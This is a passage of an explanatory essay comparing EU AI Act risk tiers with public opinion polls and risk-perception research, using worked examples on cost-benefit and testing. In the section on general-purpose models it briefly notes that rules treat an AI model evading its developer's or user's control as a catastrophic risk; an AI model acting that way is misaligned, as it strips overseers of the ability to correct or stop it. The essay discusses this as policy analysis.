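Democrats and Republicans differ more in how worried they are about AI than in what worries them most. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control and workers. Among lower priorities, Democrats gave more importance to limiting environmental harm, and Republicans to economic growth and competition with countries such as China.

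The partisan gap in American concern about AI ending humanity is recent. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar split in a poll of 18 to 21 September, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. A risk tier based on American opinion about extinction would therefore have had cross-party support in 2023, though fewer people were concerned then. Today it would have more support but a wider political divide.

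Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Dreksler and colleagues report that people in China and India are often more positive about AI than people in the United States and Britain. This finding concerns the general level of worry and doesn't establish that people there fear different things. American and British answers also don't show how EU citizens would rank the same harms, although the ratings of 48 systems differed little between the US and three EU countries.

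### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics fear that the debate about human extinction distracts people from discrimination, false information and other harms that AI already causes. If so, rising concern about extinction might make polls a poor guide to how much people worry about those other harms. Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025.

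The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports an experiment in which some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about present threats such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms, such as biased decisions and job losses. Participants remained much more concerned about these harms than about catastrophe.

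The experiments used random assignment, so they are good evidence of how a few headlines affect people's attitudes, but they are weaker evidence about a long public debate in which one subject can dominate the news for months. They also measured concern, and people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another. Parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited staff, so extinction could still displace discrimination on a legislature's agenda even if no voter became less worried about discrimination. The experiments took place before the warnings of 2026, so the lead that present harms had may since have grown or shrunk.

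### Where the law puts each worry

The table sets the worries beside EU law and some examples of US state law.

| Worry | Share who hold it | EU law | US state law | What stays uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer jobs | Quinnipiac University Poll: 70% expect fewer job opportunities | High-risk tier for software that helps hire or dismiss people | Illinois forbids discriminatory AI in hiring; New York's layoff notices ask about automation | Replacement of workers by lawful, accurate systems |
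| Loss of human control | Quinnipiac University Poll: 73% concerned about human survival | Duties on models with systemic risk | California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | Any fixed limit on capability |
| Misuse by people | Quinnipiac University Poll: 52% fear it more than autonomous agents | Bans on some manipulation; model duties on weapons and cyberattacks | California's model law; ordinary fraud law | Much everyday fraud, except through criminal law |
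| Fakes, dependence and lost skills | Navigator Research: 35% put them in their top two | Labels for deepfakes; bans on some manipulation and on intimate fakes | Many states restrict election or intimate fakes | Dependence and lost skills |
| Data centres | Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*: 65% oppose one in their community | No tier; some energy reporting | Oregon sets separate electricity rates for large data centres | Siting and water, except through planning and environmental law |
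| Speed of development | AP-NORC: 64% say too fast | No tier | California's duties set no speed limit | The pace itself |

The shares are not comparable down the column, because each comes from a different question.

### Why hiring software has a tier and job loss does not

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. EU law on such a truck would cover whether it drives safely, but not what happens to the driver it replaces.

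The Act ties its duties to a system's intended purpose and to the harm it does to health, safety or fundamental rights. Hiring software fits this well because it makes or shapes a decision about an identifiable applicant, the decision can be wrong or discriminatory, and better data or a human check can reduce the error. Job loss, however, doesn't depend on an error. The better a system meets the high-risk requirements on accuracy and reliability, the more willing an employer may be to give it a whole job.

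Intended purpose wouldn't help a regulator identify these systems either. One insurer might use a claims program to clear a backlog, and another might use the same program to replace half its claims staff. The harm also builds up across thousands of employers, none of whom causes mass unemployment alone.

EU law already addresses parts of the problem of AI replacing jobs. Rules on collective redundancies make employers consult workers' representatives before large layoffs, and the AI Act requires employers to tell staff before they use a high-risk system at work. Neither measure limits how many jobs AI may replace. For that, governments would have to turn to retraining, taxes, unemployment insurance or labour law. A new risk tier would not necessarily fill the gap.

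### Why military AI falls outside the Act

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble says international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. A program that picks out people in drone footage can therefore be subject to the Act's high-risk duties when border police use it but exempt from the Act when an army does. If someone later uses the army's version for a civilian purpose, the Act applies to that use.

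Surveys suggest that the public does not separate civilian from military AI as sharply as the Act does. In March 2026 CBS News asked 2,500 American adults which tasks AI should do. People who would not want AI to manage their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. This looks like a general reluctance to hand tasks to AI.

### How far the rules for models reach loss of control

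The Act comes closest to addressing the fear of losing control of AI in its chapter on general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 requires signatories to assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The others are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the code also covers some of the misuse that people fear.

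California's 2025 law on frontier models also counts a model evading the control of its developer or user as a catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over a billion dollars in damage.

These rules address the worry about control, but they don't do what many worried people ask for. Thirty per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. The EU doesn't limit how capable models can become or how fast companies can develop them. Its Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the market, but under the code the developer first proposes what level of risk is acceptable. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so whether it covers a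 powerful model that a company uses only internally is open to dispute. The law fits better with another result from the same poll, in which 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

### Fakes, children and data centres

The AI Act's rules on deception are light compared with the public's worry about it. Viewers can learn from a label that a political video is synthetic, but only if whoever made it follows the labelling rule. A criminal who clones a voice to get money has no reason to label the result. Police can still pursue the fraud, so ordinary criminal law and whatever protections developers build into their models matter more here than the Act.

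The Act's rules on harm to children fall into several tiers. It bans AI that exploits a child's age to cause significant harm, and it classes software that grades pupils as high-risk. A companion chatbot that a teenager talks to every evening may carry only a disclosure duty, though some US states have stricter rules for such products. Polls do not measure concern about children well. Navigator grouped students who fail to develop skills with fake content and dependence on AI in a single answer option, so its 35 per cent figure is not a precise measure of concern about children.

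Public worry about data centres is as much about local effects as about AI. Texas Scorecard reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, opponents' reasons included electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent). The Act makes developers of many general-purpose models document energy consumption, but a town that doesn't want a data centre has to rely on planning and utility law. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, a University of Chicago energy institute, reports a 2025 poll that compared AI's environmental impact with that of other industries. The poll found 72 per cent at least somewhat concerned about AI's impact, but it didn't compare that concern with fear of unemployment or of fakes, so the headline doesn't mean that this worry outranks the rest.

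### Uses that the law restricts and many people accept

Surveys of named uses also turn up the reverse case, in which the law is stricter than many people.

| Named use | Treatment under EU law | What surveys found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police face recognition | Live use in public banned with exceptions; identification from recordings high-risk | Americans were more open to it than to AI in jobs, loans and health care |
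| Reading medical scans | Usually high-risk, as part of a medical device | 81% of Americans wanted AI and a human together, 14% a human alone |
| Detecting fatigue in lorry drivers | Strict safeguards | Austrians saw the requirements as excessive |
| Hiring, loans, college admission, parole and medical priority | Mostly high-risk | 45–54% of Americans wanted no AI at all |
| Acting on a person's behalf without approval | No tier of its own | 72% of Britons would not trust AI to do it |

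The finding on face recognition comes from Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), published that April. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at the university, suggested that people may see the technology as protecting society, whereas AI in lending or hiring affects them personally. The Act places live police face recognition in a higher tier than hiring software, so the public may rank the two differently than the Act does.

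The gap between American opinion and the EU AI Act on face recognition is smaller than it looks. Americans who accept AI that helps to identify a suspect may be thinking of a photograph from a crime scene, and the Act permits that use under its high-risk rules. The Act's ban on live recognition also has exceptions, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. People may also accept face recognition because they want the suspect caught, even if they think it is dangerous. And most of the citizens who chose to respond to the European Commission's 2020 consultation wanted a ban.

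The medical result gives some support to the high-risk tier's requirement for human oversight. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), most people wanted both AI and a human to read scans, even when told to suppose that the AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent would rely on AI alone. The people who wanted both value a human check for more than its effect on the error rate, and the Act's definition of risk does not easily cover that added value.

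Many Americans want stricter limits than the Act sets on AI in decisions about people's lives. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent said AI should play no part. Roughly four in ten would accept it under supervision, as the Act generally does, or had no view.

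Support for banning high-risk systems was far lower in the four-country study, and the wording probably explains much of the difference. People can say that a bank shouldn't use AI to decide on loans without wanting the state to forbid it. The Rutgers survey also named decisions with obvious consequences for the person concerned.

The 72 per cent of Britons who wouldn't trust AI to act for them without approval were objecting to its autonomy, whatever the task. Under the Act, autonomy is one of the criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list, but it does not by itself make a system high-risk. An AI agent that books a holiday may be in the minimal-risk tier, and the same agent may become high-risk if its provider markets it for screening job applicants.

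## The view that tiers should follow assessed harm

People who think tiers should follow assessed harm would not create a tier for AI agents just because most Britons wouldn't trust an agent to act without approval. They would first want to know how often these agents hurt someone, how badly, and how much of that harm a new duty would prevent.

Supporters of this view don't have to think the public is foolish. Most people can't test their own drinking water for carcinogens or audit the software that screened their job application, so they go by what they hear, which depends on what makes the news. A regulator can commission tests and collect accident reports. On this view, people want protection from harm, and a regulator who follows the polls when they are wrong gives them less of it. This approach can also make rules stricter, since a use that worries few people but turns out to do a lot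 of damage belongs in a higher tier than the public would choose.

### Headlines, alarms and misplaced priorities

Stephen Breyer, a federal appeals judge who joined the US Supreme Court a year later, made much of this argument in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He argued that American agencies chose which hazards to tackle almost at random, because attention followed the headlines. In his account, a news story alarmed the public and Congress responded with strict, detailed statutes. Agencies then made cautious assumptions where they lacked data, which made the next hazard look frightening too.

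One of Breyer's examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, from a case in his own court. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. A final stage of cleaning would have cost about $9.3 million and raised that to 245 days, although no children played there because it was a swamp. He wanted a small corps of experienced civil servants, with some protection from politics, who could compare hazards across agencies and move money to where it would prevent more harm.

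In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how public alarm can reinforce itself. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can recall an example. When they hear neighbours discuss a danger, they take that as evidence and pass it on, although everyone may be relying on the same original story. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. One of the paper's main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls beside an old chemical dump. Alarm there in the late 1970s led to an evacuation and helped produce a national clean-up law. According to the paper, follow-up studies found no firm evidence of serious harm to the residents' health.

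The rise in British worry about AI after a week of warnings in September 2026 could be a cascade of this kind. It could equally be people learning from sound warnings. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the danger is real, so the theory gives a reason to check a public alarm but can't show that any particular alarm is false.

Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* (2002) adds that misplaced priorities lead to avoidable deaths. He cites an estimate by Tammy Tengs and John Graham that the United States could save about 60,000 more lives a year, at no extra cost, by moving money from expensive life-saving measures to cheap ones. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman objected that many of the expensive environmental measures in the comparison had never taken effect, which would leave much less money to move. Even so, an inspector checking a trivial hazard can't be checking a serious one. Nobody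 has produced a similar comparison for AI rules, so the amount of harm the present tiers fail to prevent is unknown.

### The harmless water in Happyville

Portney (1992) posed the problem as a puzzle in *Trouble in Happyville*. Happyville has 1,000 adults, and its water contains a natural substance that they all believe may cause cancer. The world's ten best risk assessors, several of whom work for an anti-cancer campaign group, find no sign that it does, even at much higher doses. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and well. The residents distrust all government officials and remain frightened, and each is truly willing to pay $1,000 a year to have the substance removed. Portney asked what the annual benefits of removing it would be.

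Economists generally measure a benefit by what people will pay for it, which here is 1,000 × $1,000, or $1 million a year. A treatment plant that cost $600,000 a year would therefore pass a cost-benefit test. But by the assessors' evidence it would prevent no cancers, so the town would spend $600,000 a year and get no health benefit.

The residents' offer also implies a belief about the risk. If they would pay $10 million per death avoided, an offer of $1,000 implies a believed risk of 1 in 10,000 per person per year, or one death in the town every ten years. The assessors admit that nobody can prove the substance harmless, so a careful director might allow a 1 per cent chance that the residents are right. The plant's expected benefit is then $10,000 a year. At $600,000, it would cost $600 million per expected death prevented, and the same money spent on a dangerous road junction would probably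 prevent far more deaths.

Portney then changed the story so that the substance comes from a factory, the $1,000 figure comes from a good survey, and someone has sued the company. He asked whether readers who had answered "$1 million" would support $1 million a year in damages, given the same evidence that the substance is harmless. The company would be paying for harm that nobody can find, whereas in the first version frightened people spend the same sum of their own money. AI tiers are more like the second version because the provider has to meet the duties, although it may pass some of the cost on to customers. Anyone who would refuse the damages has a reason to object to a tier based only on public worry.

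However, fear is unpleasant in itself. Partly for this reason, Johansson-Stenman (2008) argues in *Mad cows, terrorism and junk food* that people's well-being depends on both objective and perceived risk. The benefit in Happyville is therefore above zero even if the water is safe. But most of the $1 million is what residents would pay to avoid cancer, so it doesn't follow that the whole sum counts.

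### When a regulator who disagrees should still act

Frightened people also change what they do. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, model two kinds of director. The "populist" maximises social welfare as measured by the citizens' pessimistic beliefs, while the "paternalist" maximises it according to his own beliefs. The populist may well invest in cleaning the water. More surprisingly, the paternalist may invest too, although he thinks the water is safe, because he has to take into account how citizens respond to regulation.

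This could happen if residents buy bottled water. Suppose each spends $300 a year on it and would pay another $700 to stop worrying about cooking and washing with tap water. The populist counts the full $1,000. The paternalist ignores the $700 because he thinks the water is already safe, but he counts the $300 because residents would save it if they went back to the tap. He should therefore build the plant if it costs less than $300,000 a year, while the populist would spend up to $1 million.

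A little algebra, simpler than a full model of the town, shows what drives the result. Say that a person who uses an amount x of something gets a benefit of ax − x²/2, where a is a constant. The person expects each unit to do harm of ph, and the regulator expects qh, where p and q are their estimates of the probability and h is the severity. The person will use a − ph, while the regulator thinks a − qh would be best. Welfare, as the regulator counts it, is then

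W = (a − qh)²/2 − (p − q)²h²/2.

The first term is the welfare people would have if they shared the regulator's beliefs, and the second is the welfare they lose by acting on different beliefs. In Happyville q is zero, so only the second term depends on h. With a = 10 and ph = 4, people use 6 units instead of 10 and lose 8 units of welfare. A measure that halves h raises their use to 8 and cuts the loss to 2. The paternalist should therefore pay up to 6 for that measure, while the populist would pay up to 14. If the public shared the paternalist's beliefs, he should pay nothing for it.

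The loss is the same whether people fear the product too much or too little, because the gap between the beliefs is squared. The working paper *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* reports more generally that, in many situations, the change in policy depends on how far apart the beliefs are and not on who is more worried. But a wider gap doesn't always justify a stricter rule. The paper also derives the condition under which a wider gap always lowers the regulator's decision.

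Someone who wants AI risk tiers to follow assessed harm can't ignore mistaken fears. If patients skip cancer screening because they wrongly distrust an accurate AI scan reader, the resulting illness is real harm. An outside check of the reader that persuaded them to return could be worth its cost even if it never found a fault.

However, the check has to change what people do. If only half of Happyville believed that the plant worked, the saving on bottled water would fall to $150,000. Salanié and Treich (2005), in *Designing a public regulation when risk perceptions differ comparing paternalism and populism*, suggest that public authorities may fail to build consensus because they lack credibility. The Austrian survey found that extra safeguards do little to persuade people who see AI as particularly risky. Much of the Act's high-risk list also covers systems that people can't easily avoid.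 A student whose school uses an essay grader has no alternative like bottled water, so the regulator has less behaviour to correct. The argument works better for products that people choose, such as chatbots.

### What "truly risk-based" tiers would look like

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024), a law professor at the University of Tartu, considers whether the AI Act's tiers follow assessed harm. He supports risk-based regulation but thinks the Act often fails to deliver it. The European arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported the paper. Ebers discloses this on the first page and says the research is independent and the views are his own. Many such companies would gain from lighter duties, so his examples deserve a closer look.

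Ebers's complaint about evidence is hard to dismiss. The Commission conceded when it wrote its proposal that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Ebers argues that it relied on public consultations with closed questions instead of studying particular uses in practice, and then departed in places from what the respondents had agreed on. Parliament and the member states added further bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. He concludes that the tiers are a political compromise and "largely arbitrary", which would mean they follow neither measured harm nor public opinion.

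Ebers also objects that the Act assigns tiers by typical use, regardless of what a particular system does. A tool that finds duplicates in a dataset can be listed as high-risk because of the sector it serves, and its provider must then document why it should be exempt. A robot that chats every day with elderly people in care may not be subject to the high-risk duties if it is not a medical device, despite its possible effects on their mental health. Here, assessed harm and public unease about chatbots might both justify a higher tier. His objection that the Act leaves out the most dangerous applications, including military robots and self-driving cars, is weaker because vehicle safety law covers the cars.

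Ebers would also weigh benefits. A medical system that nobody can fully explain may be more accurate than one that doctors can follow step by step. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the benefits outweigh the risk from this lack of explanation, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read the Act differently. They think lawmakers drew up the tiers by first weighing a system's possible harm against its purpose, and then weighing the remaining risk against the burden of regulating it. That explains why emotion recognition at work is generally illegal but lawful for medical or safety reasons. Both readings can be partly right. Lawmakers considered benefits when they wrote the categories, but a provider whose product falls squarely within one can't leave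 it by showing that the product does a lot of good.

### No calculation behind the tiers

The view that tiers should follow assessed harm assumes that someone has assessed the harm. Gasiola and colleagues find no method for calculating risk in the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. If the official ranking, like the public's, doesn't come from a calculation, its defenders can't call the public mistaken merely for disagreeing with it.

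The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but does not specify how to measure either or how to combine them. Probability depends on what counts as an event. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, the chance that it does so at least once in ten million conversations is above 99.99 per cent, and about ten cases are likely. The estimate also depends on how the assessor treats missing evidence. A company that tests a system 30 times and sees no harm could report a probability of zero. A cautious statistician would say only that the rate is probably below 10 per cent, and would need about 300 clean tests to bring that down to 1 per cent.

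Severity has no agreed unit. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad, but nobody has set a monetary value on damage to democracy or free expression. The Commission said it couldn't quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money. Gasiola and colleagues think assessors can still rank such harms by severity. Ebers is more sceptical and argues that a sliding scale of risk is a poor tool for protecting rights, because an activity either violates a right or doesn't. This argument is awkward for his own position, since many uses are listed as high-risk because they threaten rights.

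How an assessor combines probability and severity can change a system's tier. The simplest method multiplies each harm's probability by its severity and adds up the results. A "severity-first" regulator drops every system whose possible harms fall below some level of severity and estimates probabilities only for the rest. A "probability-first" regulator does the reverse. The table applies these methods to three invented systems, each with one possible harm.

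| Invented system | Probability | Severity | Product | High-risk if product is at least 3 | High-risk if severity is at least 100, then probability at least 0.0005 | High-risk if probability is at least 0.01, then severity at least 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| B | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | Yes | Yes | No |

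The methods use the same data, but no two of them agree on all three systems. B and C have the same product of probability and severity, yet the severity-first regulator burdens only C, while the probability-first regulator burdens only B. A member of the public who ranks B and C differently from an official may therefore accept all the same facts.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies an approach that puts severity first. It bans live face recognition by police, with some exceptions, regardless of how often the technology causes harm, and its high-risk list names uses where the harm could be severe. They add that a listed system can leave the high-risk tier if harm proves improbable. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, however, an essay grader with an excellent safety record would still be high-risk.

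They also warn of "risk hacking". Providers make some of these judgements themselves, and each has an incentive to pick the method that puts its product in a lower tier. If a company may treat "no harm observed" as "no risk", it also has an incentive to monitor its product as little as possible.

### Better assessment or more polls?

Defenders of the view can accept most of this criticism and still reject polls as the remedy. Testing an essay grader on essays that several teachers have marked can reveal how often it fails students who should have passed, which a survey can't do. In the four-country survey, most uses got middling scores, so the scores would be a poor basis for tiers even if regulators wanted to use them.

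Aviation shows that a numerical standard is possible. For functions such as flight control, engineers have to keep the probability of failure to no more than one in a billion per hour, or about one failure in 114,000 years of continuous operation. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority set a maximum failure rate and define the conditions in which it applies. Statistical tests would then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate without access to its inner workings. Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic braking system.

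The method suits brakes better than it suits many of the uses on the Act's list. The tests measure how often small random changes to an input make a system misclassify it, but don't cover deliberate attacks. An essay grader could pass and still mark down every student who writes in a regional dialect. For such systems, the assessor would need other evidence, such as error rates for different groups of students and records of successful appeals. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating probability under several interpretations, since none suits every case. If regulators prescribed which interpretations to use, providers would have less room for risk hacking.

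Even with better testing, someone still has to choose the acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl separate that choice from measurement because it is a value judgement, and Gasiola and colleagues call the choice of a method for quantifying risk political. An assessor can find that an AI grader wrongly fails one student in 500, but testing can't determine whether that is too many, or whether a wrongly failed exam is worse than a wrongly refused loan. The psychologist Paul Slovic and the legal scholar Dan Kahan argue that such values also shape how the public perceives risk.

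## The view that public perception should help set the tiers

Those who want public perception to help set the tiers argue that people who call something risky mean more than the expected number of injuries, and that the law should take much of this extra meaning into account. They rarely claim that the public can estimate a failure rate better than an engineer can.

### Why nuclear power came first and twentieth

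Much of the evidence comes from a group of psychologists in Oregon. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr had used accident statistics to infer which risks society accepts. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people directly. 76 members of a local League of Women Voters and their spouses judged 30 activities and technologies, from power mowers to nuclear power. They also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and how well science understands it.

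Ratings of different qualities tended to rise and fall together, so the psychologists could use factor analysis to reduce them to a few underlying scores. A larger study covered 90 hazards and 18 qualities, and a repeat in 1987 gave similar results. Paul Slovic described the study's two main factors in "Perception of Risk", published in *Science* that year. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfair in how it distributes risks and benefits. It scores high on unfamiliarity if it seems new, invisible, slow to show its effects and poorly understood. Reactor accidents score high on both and bicycles low on both, while handguns are dreaded but familiar. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity, and the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to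 regulate it.

Slovic also compared how lay people and experts ranked the original 30 hazards. League members ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The League ranked X-rays 22nd, and the experts ranked them seventh. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard causes in a year. When asked to estimate deaths in an average year, League members gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30 hazards, so ignorance of the death toll doesn't explain their ranking. They considered it the riskiest partly because they thought a disastrous year could kill very large numbers of people.

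Slovic concluded that "there is wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions", and the error deserves equal attention. The League members may have been wrong about how many people a disastrous year would kill, which is a factual question. The ratings also show only correlations, and someone who already dislikes a technology may call it unfair and uncontrollable for that reason. In later experiments by Melissa Finucane, Slovic and others, telling people only that a technology had large benefits tended to make them think it less risky. The Austrians who valued fatigue detectors for lorry drivers may have judged them in the same way. A high dread score suggests which qualities may matter to people, but doesn't establish that each one is a good reason for a stricter rule.

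### Two AI systems with the same expected harm

Imagine a budgeting app that adults choose to install, and a program that a welfare agency uses to decide who still qualifies for benefits. Each year, the app's bad advice costs about 200 users a month's income. The welfare program usually works, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update stops payments to 20,000 people for a month. The expected harm is the same, at 200 people a year (0.01 × 20,000).

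| Quality | Budgeting app | Welfare program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice | Users install it and can delete it | Claimants can avoid it only by giving up the benefit |
| Fairness | Users bear the risk and get the benefit | Claimants bear the risk; the agency saves money |
| Catastrophic potential | About 200 people every year | Nobody in most years, 20,000 in a bad one |

The last row may point to harm that the estimate missed. If the agency's appeals office could restore payments to 500 people a month, 20,000 people would wait up to 40 months, and 20.5 months on average. The expected loss would be 0.01 × 20,000 × 20.5, or 4,100 months of income a year, compared with 200 for the app. A regulator who follows assessed harm should put the welfare program in a higher tier once somebody points this out. Public dread of mass failure is a useful clue here that the assessor should look again.

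Choice and fairness, by contrast, would still matter if the estimate of harm were perfect. A claimant can accept that both systems harm equally many people and still want the welfare program to carry duties that the app doesn't, such as a duty to explain each decision, because she thinks an agency that imposes a risk on people for its own convenience owes them more than a company whose customers can leave.

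Sunstein points out that voluntariness is a matter of degree and depends on how much people know about a risk and how hard it is for them to avoid it. This improves the argument without defeating it. An app user who couldn't have known that the advice was bad hasn't meaningfully chosen the risk, so a duty to disclose known faults makes sense even for the app.

Unfamiliarity supports a more temporary rule, so a tier based on it should have an expiry date. Suppose experts expect each of two programs to reject 1 per cent of valid claims. The first estimate comes from ten years of records, while the second is a guess that combines a three-in-four chance of no errors with a one-in-four chance that the program rejects 4 per cent. A trial of the second program on 500 valid claims would produce either no errors or about 20, so a regulator has good reason to restrict that program until the trial is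 over. The same trial would add little to the first program's ten years of records.

The AI Act's criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list already include some of these qualities, such as whether people can opt out. The Act doesn't fix how much weight each criterion gets, so public views could help set the weights without any change to the criteria. The four-country survey can't supply those weights because it asked for a single score for the risk to each right. Lima and colleagues acknowledge that perceived risk can have several dimensions.

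### What experts have no special authority to decide

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein listed mental shortcuts and social pressures that inflate public fears, and recommended that experts insulated from politics set policy by cost-benefit analysis. Yale law professor Dan Kahan, Slovic and two others objected in a 2006 review, *Fear of Democracy*, that he had overlooked cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about danger that fit one's idea of a good society.

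The theory places people on two scales. One runs from support for fixed ranks and authority to support for equality, and the other from individual to collective solutions. A person who favours markets and established authority tends to see industry as fairly safe, because admitting a danger would invite rules on business, while an egalitarian who distrusts big companies tends to see it as dangerous. The theory thus explains divisions within the public that mental shortcuts alone do not. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan's own account of the dispute, many fights over risk set parts of the public against each other, as with climate change, guns and nuclear power.

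Police use of face recognition could easily become such a fight. An engineer can measure how often the software misidentifies people, but that skill gives the engineer no special authority on whether the police should be able to follow everyone across a city, which is a question about power. Kahan and colleagues argue that expert cost-benefit analysis separates the law from ordinary people's views of a good society.

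Sunstein had anticipated part of this argument in *The Laws of Fear* (2001), an essay on Slovic's work that predates Sunstein's book of nearly the same name. He considered whether ordinary people have a rationality of their own, and concluded that they make many mistakes about risk and that sensible policy follows the statistics. In his reply to the 2006 review, he agreed that officials must respect people's values but wrote that "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". He held that a false belief about danger is still false when people's values lead them to it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing such perceptions as faulty reasoning.

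Part of this dispute can be tested. If people disagree about risk because they think carelessly, careful thinkers should agree more. But the Cultural Cognition Project reports that the people most inclined to deliberate reasoning were the most divided on subjects such as climate change and fracking. In one experiment, Kahan and others gave people a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Fewer than half read it correctly, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When a similar table was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped people much more if the right answer suited their politics. Later attempts to repeat the experiment haven't always found that this skill widens the political gap.

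These findings weaken Sunstein's explanation more than his conclusion. If a clever person misreads a table for political reasons, a regulator still has no reason to copy the mistake. But the findings do undermine the hope that more careful thought would lead the public to agree with experts, though on subjects that aren't culturally contested, such as mobile phone radiation, people who know more science do tend to agree with scientists.

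AI seems to lie in between, because Americans now divide politically over the danger of extinction but much less over human control and jobs. If the divide spreads to particular uses, the average rating will be a compromise that few people in either camp would choose. Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that it protects the law from a divisive politics in which each side seeks endorsement of its own way of life. Their argument gives elected politicians a much stronger reason to debate how face recognition affects the relationship between citizens and the police than it gives the Commission to turn survey averages into tiers.

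Sunstein's remedy also requires separating facts from values, which is difficult. People who call for a ban combine a belief about what something does with a view of how bad that would be, so a regulator can't tell from the call alone which part experts would dispute. Ideally, the regulator would respond to what people would want if they had the facts right. Cost-benefit analysts try to approximate this by combining scientific estimates of a risk with the price people put on it, often taken from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. If workers accept €500 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is €5 million per death avoided. But those workers took the risk in exchange for pay. Welfare claimants had no such choice, so applying the workers' price to them ignores the quality that made the two systems in the example differ.

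### Which mistakes a regulator should prefer

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette defended lay judgement on other grounds in *Risk and Rationality* (1991). She argued that nobody can contrast perceived risk with "actual" risk, because experts' figures are estimates too. Where data are scarce, experts fill the gaps with assumptions and are often overconfident. She did not conclude that all opinions about risk are equally good. In her view, people can rationally reject a small risk if they never consented to it or if others get all the benefit.

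Shrader-Frechette's argument about errors is probably the most useful one for AI. A regulator can restrict a safe technology, which mostly hurts the producer, or approve a dangerous one, which mostly hurts the public. Scientists usually guard more carefully against the first error, a false alarm, but she thought that regulators facing serious and uncertain risks should guard more carefully against the second.

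Suppose a regulator considers exam-grading software acceptable if it wrongly fails 1 per cent of the students who should pass, and unacceptable if it wrongly fails 2 per cent. In a test on 500 essays that deserve a pass, acceptable software would make about five errors and unacceptable software about ten, but the results can overlap by chance.

| Rule | Acceptable software restricted | Unacceptable software approved |
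| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrict only after 10 or more errors | 3% | 46% |
| Approve only with 4 or fewer errors | 56% | 3% |

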